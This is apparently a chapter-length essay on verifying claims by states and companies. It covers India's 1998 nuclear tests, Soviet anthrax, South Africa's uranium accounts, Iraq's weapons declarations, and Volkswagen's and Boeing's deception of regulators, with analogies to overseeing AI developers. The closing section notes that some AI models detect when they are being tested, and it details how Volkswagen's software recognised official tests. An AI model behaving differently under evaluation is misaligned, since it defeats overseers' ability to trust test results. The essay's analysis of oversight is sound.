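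In 1998 the Indian teams avoided giving those signs. They worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site, so that from above they looked like soldiers maintaining it. They used code words over the radio. Fair adds that they timed their work for the gaps in satellite coverage.

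Clark also says that India staged missile preparations on its east coast to draw the satellites away. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official American inquiry into the failure, said that he "wouldn't give too much credence" to that report. Ordinary activity at Pokhran probably did more to hide the test preparations. India had kept the site busy since 1995, so a little extra movement did not stand out.

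Jeremiah accepted that the United States "probably did suffer a little bit" from disclosing its evidence, and blamed press reports as well as the ambassador. He still defended the disclosure, because he thought that it had probably averted a test in 1995 or 1996 and that unused intelligence has no value. That defence depends on how close Rao came to testing, and Burr's documents suggest that he had never decided to test. If so, the Americans gained very little by revealing their methods. But Wisner could not have known this in December 1995, and an accusation without evidence would have been easier to dismiss.

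A regulator faces the same choice when it learns from a whistleblower or a computer log that a developer has hidden something. If it confronts the developer with the log, it may stop the conduct, but the developer will then know which records to keep free of evidence next time. The regulator loses less if it has a second source that it does not mention. Jeremiah made this point in poker terms, saying that one need not show every hole card.

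### Why analysts expected no test

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report remains secret, but Jeremiah described its conclusions at a press conference on 2 June, and the CIA (1998) published a transcript. He thought the main fault was an assumption, shared by intelligence officers and policymakers, that the BJP "would behave as we behave". American politicians often drop campaign promises once in office, so the Americans expected Vajpayee to do the same. They also could not see why India would give up trade and aid for a test. Jeremiah said the BJP was "dead serious", and the memory of its few days in power in 1996 made it want to act fast.

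Fair explains why testing made sense to the Indian government. Indian scientists knew that the 1974 test had not given them a reliable weapon. They expected testing to have much worse consequences for India after a review conference on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1999, so they had reason to test before then. The American officials she interviewed knew the conference worried India, but all of them played the worry down. A year later, one was still baffled that India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising".

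Best told Congress that analysts tend to discount actions that look irrational to them. He compared the case with Pearl Harbor and with the Soviet missiles that reached Cuba in 1962. Scholars outside government made the same mistake. One predicted, in the May/June 1998 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". On 13 April, five days after Vajpayee decided to test, the CIA finished a paper on the new government. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) reports that the paper suggested no change of nuclear policy was imminent.

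The BJP had said two incompatible things in public. Jeremiah criticised the analysts for discounting its manifesto, but also defended them by pointing out that Indian officials had since said "we will not test". Neither statement had hurt the party much, because the reassurances pleased Washington and the manifesto pleased voters, most of whom approved of testing in a poll of December 1995. Vajpayee's conduct was a better guide, because he had already ordered tests once. Washington may not have known about that order, but it had noticed the activity at Pokhran in 1996 and had a record of his question to Wisner. An official who hears a reassurance from an AI developer can likewise compare it with what the company tells investors and with what it did the last time it faced a similar choice.

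Pakistan had also warned the United States. According to a reporter at the 14 May briefing, Sharif had written to Clinton on 3 April that India was about to make its nuclear programme operational. When another reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistani warnings, he joked that they had been coming "since about 1974". This warning was correct, but Pakistan had an interest in accusing its rival, and people stop listening to warnings that have been repeated for 24 years.

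The US intelligence agencies had also put little effort into watching India. Only one analyst regularly covered its nuclear programme. When Jeremiah later assigned ten analysts to it for five days, they could piece together, with hindsight, signs that something might be happening. On 12 May an American official told Gertz that "our overhead saw and heard nothing" (*India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*). Burr, however, says that satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Jeremiah recommended more analysts, better coordination between agencies, and outside experts to challenge the common view. Best doubted that such measures would stop analysts from assuming that others think as they do. In reviewing their failure to predict India's 1974 test, the agencies had already blamed low priority and poor communication, and Richelson finds that review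 and Jeremiah's "strikingly similar".

### A surprise in timing or in substance?

Tenet later wrote in his memoir that the United States knew India had the desire, intent and capability, but that "the timing of the tests caught us by surprise" (quoted in Onmanorama, 2018). A State Department official likewise told Fair that the surprise was "tactical, but not strategic". On this view, Washington knew that India would probably test one day and missed only the date. This view has some support, as a Defense Department official recalled that the American ambassador in Delhi, Richard Celeste, had warned that India might test within about a year.

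Other officials told Fair that nobody had believed India had a reason to test. The US government had also made no plan for a test. Her interviewees knew of no exercise that rehearsed a response to one, although the agencies had held many on war between India and Pakistan. A government that expected a test but did not know the date would have prepared for it. Fair claims only that the tests *should* have been at most a tactical surprise, and the evidence supports her, since the United States had enough information to expect a test and did not act on it.

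Earlier warning might not have stopped India. Jeremiah thought it would not have, and Fair agrees that the United States had too little influence in Delhi. But Washington could have used the time to prepare an offer to Pakistan. Instead it put together a package of aid and security assurances in the two weeks after India's tests. Simons took a copy to Sharif's residence on the morning of 28 May and waited outside while the Pakistani leaders met. Simons thought they had probably already decided to test, and Pakistan did so that day.

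## Declarations that no weapons exist: the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq

Indian leaders misled the United States about what they were going to do. Other governments have made declarations about weapons they already had or had given up, and inspectors can check those declarations if they know where to look. The Soviet Union denied for years that it had a biological weapons programme while it ran the largest in the world. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before admitting it had built them, and inspectors then confirmed most of its account. Iraq lied about its weapons in 1991 and told the truth in 2002, but the United States and Britain did not believe it and went to war.

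### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, which joined at the start, could veto any action there.

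The ban also depends on purpose. Members may keep dangerous germs in amounts they can justify for protection or other peaceful uses, such as making vaccines. In the 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, and used its institutes for weapons research alongside the army's laboratories. According to Infection Control Today, a trade magazine, the Soviet Union maintained and expanded its programme in secret for decades.

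In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, and American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from it. Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

The meat story was persuasive because parts of it were true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle died of it south of the city that spring. During the outbreak, officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and put up posters warning people not to eat it. In 1988, two Soviet physicians who had treated patients in the outbreak presented their figures in the United States: 79 people with intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and 17 with skin infections, all of whom survived. Four of the Western scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist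 Matthew Meselson, thought the case plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies. They say so in their later study that refuted the meat story, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

Insiders were the first to expose the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, left for the United States in 1992. He later told the American television programme Frontline that workers at Compound 19 had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Alibek had not been there in 1979, and a defector may exaggerate to please his hosts, so his account needed support from other kinds of evidence.

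Meselson's team got permission to work in Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and friends. They used these to work out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of them had probably been in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

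Some patients neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes in the strip that began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday but very rarely during the rest of the month. Livestock died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind. The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, perhaps as little as a few milligrams and at most about a gram.

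This proved where the anthrax came from but not why it was there. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979, and anthrax can also leak from a vaccine laboratory. The case that the Soviet Union broke the treaty rests more on the defectors and on Russia's own admissions. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". But the head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee biological disarmament said he doubted that explanation.

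### What the visits achieved, and the problem of dual use

Pasechnik's information led Britain and the United States to press for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. This equipment was hard to explain as vaccine work, but their hosts insisted that everything was defensive. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites, and later to military ones. The non-military visits went ahead, but the governments never agreed on terms for the military ones. Frontline reported years later that Russia still had not let Western inspectors into the military site at Sverdlovsk. The visits helped to extract an admission that the programme had existed, but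 they could not establish that all of it had ended.

Even with more access, the experts might still have argued about purpose, because vaccine research and weapons research are so similar. According to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*, Soviet scientists made their vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give a patient the vaccine and antibiotics together. The same resistance in a virulent strain would make infections from a weapon harder to treat, and the article infers that the Soviet Union probably developed such strains too. An inspector who found a resistant strain in a freezer would have learned what the laboratory could do without learning its purpose.

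The quantity of anthrax is a better clue, because a weapons programme needs far more than a vaccine programme does. But a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

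Some dangerous AI capabilities can also be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. A regulator has little to check when a company gives an assurance that its work is "defensive", and more when the assurance covers what the model can do and who may use it.

### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa, like the Soviet Union, made false statements about its weapons. It completed its first nuclear device in November 1979, but in a secret memorandum of May 1981 it told the United States that its nuclear programmes were "geared to the peaceful application of nuclear energy" (Pabian, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, 1995).

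Its foreign minister, Pik Botha, also promised President Ronald Reagan that South Africa would not explode a device without first informing the United States. South Africa says it never tested one, so the promise held, but it was easy to keep because the government would have wanted Washington to know about a test. Its plan for a military emergency was to reveal the weapons privately to Western governments and to test one only if they still refused to help.

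President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled in February 1990, when it had six complete devices and parts of a seventh. He thought they had become an obstacle to better foreign relations now that the war in Angola was settled and the Soviet Union was in decline. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, an inventory of its nuclear material with no mention of weapons. An IAEA inspector recalled in an interview with PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the South Africans had melted the uranium from their bombs into ingots and included these in the inventory.

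Inspectors therefore began checking the material before they knew its history. They asked to visit a site in the Kalahari desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) records that their hosts described it as an air force store and workshop. It was almost certainly the shed that South Africa, according to Pabian, had put up in 1988 to hide work on a nuclear test shaft. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing at the site. They were right that no test had taken place there, but the samples could not show whether one had been planned.

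They did better with the uranium, because they could use a material balance, which is a form of bookkeeping. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need in much higher concentration. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less. It cannot create or destroy any, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

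If the right-hand side falls short, the owner may have hidden some of the product.

Suppose a plant processed 10,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 71 kg of uranium-235, without losing any, and its owner declared 50 kg of product enriched to 90% uranium-235. That product would contain 45 kg of uranium-235, so the other 9,950 kg of uranium should contain 26 kg, or 0.26%. If the owner measured that concentration only to within 0.05 percentage points, inspectors could not tell whether 5 kg of uranium-235 was missing, a ninth of the amount in the declared product.

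South Africa's accounts had this weakness. The IAEA's calculations in 1992 did not balance for either of the country's enrichment plants. The managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. So the inspectors checked other records, including electricity use and which parts of the plant had been running, and found that these agreed with the declared production. After de Klerk announced the weapons programme in March 1993, the inspectors went through thousands more operating records and calculated how much the plant making weapons-grade uranium could have produced. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with that capacity and that the remaining discrepancy at this plant was within normal uncertainty.

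These records were convincing because many of them dated from the 1970s, long before South Africa expected inspectors. To hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to alter years of electricity, production and transfer records so that they still agreed with one another. The inspectors also chose some of the places they visited, and South Africa granted every request for access. By September 1993 they had carried out more than 150 inspections.

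They could say less about the weapons themselves. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March, the day before his announcement. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. But drawings of a bomb are dangerous in themselves, and the IAEA team recommended destroying the sensitive ones that remained. An AI developer that offers to delete a dangerous model would face the same conflict, but it could let an outside assessor examine the model and its training records first.

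Some gaps remained in 1993. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it used in experimental devices, or of how it took apart its first device. The accounts of the second enrichment plant, which made fuel for power stations, still did not balance. The IAEA did not publish its figures, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA did not conclude that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use until its annual statement for 2010, 19 years after the first inventory, even though the country was cooperating.

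### Iraq's false declarations and its true one

After Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required it to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Trade sanctions were to continue until it complied. Iraq admitted to some chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme or any effort to build a nuclear bomb. Within months inspectors found equipment for enriching uranium and documents on weapon design. Iraq also secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared.

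Iraq lied about its biological weapons for longer. UN inspectors could not find the bacteria, but by counting Iraq's purchases they discovered that it had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction of this. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of hidden documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

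Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons on his orders, which was largely true. But people who expect deception tend to remember the part of a witness's account that confirms it, and his defection became famous as proof that Iraq had lied.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, when the Security Council demanded a new and complete declaration. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration saying that it had no banned weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* gives its length as 11,807 pages. The American government called the declaration false. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, complained that it contained little new evidence on the questions left open in 1998.

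One of those questions concerned chemical bombs. Iraq had said it used about 19,500 of them during its war with Iran in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document recorded about 13,000. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that 6,500 bombs were therefore unaccounted for. Iraq could have hidden bombs or kept careless records during the war, and it had no better records to show which.

The inspectors had more success with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and materials that are easier to trace. According to Kelley, Iraq reversed its earlier behaviour in 2003 and cooperated extensively, and the IAEA thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme of any kind. Kelley was writing twenty years later, but the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had already told the Security Council on 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, that his inspectors had found no evidence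 of a revived programme.

The United States then set up the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* by Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser on the search. The group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) contradicted the government that had commissioned it, which makes its findings easier to believe. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made any since. It did find a small number of old chemical munitions. Troops found thousands more over the following years, all made before 1991.

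According to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Charles Duelfer also told the Senate that Iraq had eliminated its biological stockpile and its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war. But a summary by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, says Duelfer's group found that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons. The Acronym Institute quotes Duelfer as calling the disarmament "a tactical retreat". The declaration of December 2002 correctly said that Iraq had no such weapons, although Saddam did still want them, as some had suspected.

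### Why Iraq could not prove absence

An inspector can prove that a weapon exists by finding one, but proving that none exists requires searching everywhere it might be or accounting for everything the state ever made. Inspectors could not search all of Iraq, and people could always suggest new places to look. Kelley mentions claims that Iraq had buried material in graveyards. Accounting for everything was impossible because Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons, and with them its best evidence of innocence, and had kept poor records of the destruction. Even after 15 months in control of the country, the Survey Group allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained.

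Iraq had denied having biological weapons when it had them, so another denial carried no information. Only inspections could change anyone's mind, and an inspection that found nothing should have changed it more if inspectors were likely to find any weapons that existed. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons. If inspectors had an 80% chance of finding them but found nothing, the official should now be 64% sure. If Iraq was thought so skilled at hiding things that inspectors had only a 20% chance, the figure would fall only to 88%. A record of deception therefore raises the initial suspicion and also makes a clean inspection less reassuring.

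An official who treats every empty building as proof of clever concealment is assuming that inspectors have no chance of finding hidden weapons, so no inspection can help. An authority can guard against this mistake by writing down, before inspections begin, which findings would satisfy it. A regulator could do the same for an AI developer it has caught lying, because otherwise the developer gains nothing by becoming honest.

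Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Khrushchev had refused inspections for a similar reason. South Africa, by contrast, gained from convincing everybody that its weapons were gone. It had lied as well, but it still had its uranium and production records and wanted inspectors to examine them.

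Better verification might not have prevented the Iraq war. Patricia Lewis, in a commentary on nuclear disarmament, uses Iraq as her example when she warns that without verification a few national intelligence agencies will decide who is complying. But by March 2003 inspectors were back in Iraq and reporting what they found, and the American and British governments preferred their own intelligence. One of Kelley's six lessons is that even successful disarmament may not be accepted by everyone.

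Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. The American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, so it might have invaded even if it had believed him. But the weapons were its main public argument for war, and Britain's legal case rested on Iraq's failure to disarm. Thirteen days before the invasion, Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months.

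## Product certification: Volkswagen and Boeing

Product regulators have an easier task than the inspectors in Iraq, who had to search a whole country for weapons. A manufacturer cannot sell a new car or aircraft until it has submitted test results and won approval. Volkswagen and Boeing still misled American regulators. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned the pollution controls fully on only during official tests. Boeing described a flight-control system to the officials who set pilot training, then made the system more powerful. Those officials learned of the change only after an airliner had crashed.

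### How Volkswagen passed the tests

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model year, and another from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell in California. It tests the cars in its own laboratory and sends the agencies the results, with a description of every device that alters how the emissions controls work. In the main test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds for 31 minutes. Because the schedule is fixed, regulators can compare cars, but a carmaker that wants to cheat also knows exactly what an official test looks like.

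Volkswagen's conduct is unusually well documented because the company agreed to a statement of facts in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department in January 2017. In 2006, supervisors at the company realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma, and attract enough buyers. Engineers borrowed an idea from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi and wrote software known in American law as a defeat device. It detected official emissions tests from their set pattern of speeds. The car met the limit during tests, but at other times the software weakened the emissions controls, and emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit.

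Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 exhaust parts began to fail on customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test, partly by checking whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody steers a car on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in older cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

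Volkswagen's applications to the EPA included a signed statement that the emissions controls would cause no unreasonable risk to health, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". An uninformed employee could have signed this in good faith while supervisors in Germany knew it was false, just as Indian diplomats may have been sincere in 1998.

A laboratory test of a car with this software gives no information about its emissions on the road, because a dirty car passes as reliably as a clean one. Regulators would have learned nothing more by repeating the test. With the chance of detection close to zero, even a very large fine would not have deterred the company.

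### Three cars on the road

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that no American rule required anyone to check ordinary cars on the road. Regulators tested even used cars on laboratory rollers. In Europe, researchers had found diesel cars emitting on average four to seven times the legal limit in real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, therefore hired a team at West Virginia University to test some diesels in the United States. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

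The researchers rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, and fitted them with portable instruments. They drove all three on five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took one to Seattle and back. Their report identified the cars by letter, but two were Volkswagens with the same 2.0-litre engine and the third was a BMW.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes, compared with the federal limit | Result in CARB's laboratory |
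|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| C (BMW) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not part of the laboratory tests |

Innocent explanations did not fit the results well. The Volkswagens' emissions controls worked in the laboratory, so they were not broken. The engines were already warm on the road, and warm engines usually pollute less than cold ones. The instruments and passengers made the two Volkswagens about 10% heavier than the laboratory test assumed, but that could not account for a fifteenfold excess. One of the Los Angeles routes closely followed the streets on which engineers had modelled the laboratory test. The BMW, a heavier diesel, met the limit in most kinds of driving.

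These results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. The BMW had also greatly exceeded the limit on the hilly route, and Thompson and colleagues accused nobody. They suggested that part of car A's excess came from how it cleaned its soot filter, and they warned against generalising from three cars. But they had shown that passing the official test was little indication of how the two Volkswagens behaved on the road, and Volkswagen now had to explain why.

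### What Volkswagen told the regulators

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. According to the Justice Department, a task force worked out the fines the company might face, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap. The company kept offering repairs without revealing the cause.

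In January 2015, CARB refused to approve Audi's 3.0-litre diesels for the next model year until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same emissions problem as Volkswagen's smaller engines. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March. CARB approved the cars the next day, although Volkswagen still had not explained the smaller engines' emissions.

The regulators made more progress by threatening not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that still concealed the software. At the meeting the next day, one employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted that the company had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before.

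On 18 September, the EPA announced the violation, which covered about 482,000 cars. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the West Virginia researchers with raising the first questions. A week later, the EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The regulators now used test schedules that the software was not designed to recognise. In a letter to Volkswagen on 2 November, CARB (2015) reported that an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with 3.0-litre engines had shown the same behaviour as the smaller cars. Volkswagen publicly denied the same day that these engines contained any forbidden software. On 19 November, its officials told the EPA that the problem affected all its 3.0-litre diesels since the 2009 model year (EPA, *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected*, 2015). Volkswagen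 had admitted cheating with one engine in September and then denied cheating with another in November, so an admission does not show that a company has disclosed everything.

Volkswagen first offered a technical defence, then blamed a few people. On 8 October 2015, Michael Horn, the head of its American subsidiary, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. The plea agreement contradicts him. It describes six supervisors who knew of the deception, including one in charge of about 10,000 employees, though it contains no accusation against anyone on the company's top management board. According to the agreement, about 40 employees also deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

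According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 vehicles. The department also announced charges against six executives and employees. Volkswagen had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims over the 2.0-litre cars, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* (2017). The first cars went on sale in 2008, and the deception worked for about six years, until outsiders ran a different kind of test that cost $69,000.

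### Delegated certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners in the United States. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees examine designs and test results and approve them on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays and manages these employees, but the FAA decides which approvals to delegate. Defenders of this arrangement, called delegated certification, point out that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and that American airlines had an excellent safety record under it.

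On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX. It treated the MAX as a new version of the 737 rather than a new aircraft, the twelfth such derivative according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

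The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months before publishing its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blames both Boeing and the FAA. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report's five themes include pressure to compete with Airbus, a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalties of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report and may have been inclined to criticize a company and self-regulation, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

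One of these documents shows how delegation could fail. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training if they presented the aircraft's new flight-control software as a new function. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who was authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

### How MCAS grew

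The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines helped push the nose up, which made the pilot's controls feel lighter than the FAA's rules allowed. MCAS countered this by automatically tilting the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

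The original version of MCAS could act only in a tight, high-speed turn, which airline pilots would hardly ever fly. To activate, it required both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and unusually strong g-forces. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speeds when it was close to stalling. Boeing extended MCAS to cover these conditions. It removed the g-force requirement, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without strong g-forces. It also let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the old maximum, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS could now act soon after take-off, on the reading of a single sensor. On both flights that crashed, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and to do so again after the pilots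 had corrected it.

Each step addressed a real engineering problem. But together they turned a system for a rare manoeuvre into one that could activate in ordinary flight, which mattered greatly for deciding what pilots needed to know.

### What the training officials knew

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer course, because airlines would have to pay for simulator time. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

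In 2015 Boeing told the group that MCAS acted only in high-speed turns, which was then true. Boeing later widened the range of speeds at which it could act, but the group was still relying on the old description when it provisionally accepted the computer course in August 2016. That November Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

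In January 2021, Boeing signed an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution, in which it admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the training group by not correcting the description. According to the agreement, Forkner asked an FAA official in January 2017 to delete MCAS from the group's report, saying that it acted far outside normal flight. The final report, published that July, did not mention MCAS, and neither did the training materials of U.S. airlines. The training group learned that MCAS could act at low speed only after the crash in Indonesia.

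According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA, the officials who judged whether the MAX was fit to fly, about the wider range. Boeing could therefore say truthfully that it had informed the FAA, although the group that set pilot training did not know. A regulator with several offices needs a way to pass such information between them, and a company that claims "the government was told" should name the officials and the date.

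### Boeing's defence and the courts

Boeing said that it had followed the normal certification process and that two employees had caused the deception. The 2021 agreement largely accepted this, stating that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) instead blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, "a lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management", and the FAA's poor oversight.

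Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that his message described a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud. The verdict means only that prosecutors did not prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it weakens Boeing's account, which attributed the deception to him and one colleague. Boeing also had a reason to accept an account that cleared its senior managers. If Forkner did not know about the change until November 2016, the company had left the man who briefed the regulator unaware of an essential fact for months.

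Under the agreement, Boeing owed more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that summer, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how an independent monitor would be chosen. In 2025 the government decided not to prosecute, and Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he doubted that the new deal would hold the company to account. Relatives of the crash victims asked an appeals court to revive the case.

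Evidence from the crashes discredited Boeing's assurance. Flight recorders showed MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down, and investigators then obtained the company's internal messages. The West Virginia team had needed only instruments and three cars to show that something was wrong with the Volkswagens.

### A product that changes after approval

Volkswagen's assurances were false when made, because its cars already behaved differently under test. A better test could expose that difference. Some AI models pose a similar problem because they detect when they are being tested. Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate in 2015 but became outdated in 2016. An independent test in 2015 would have confirmed it, making the training group even more confident in a description that would be wrong the following year.

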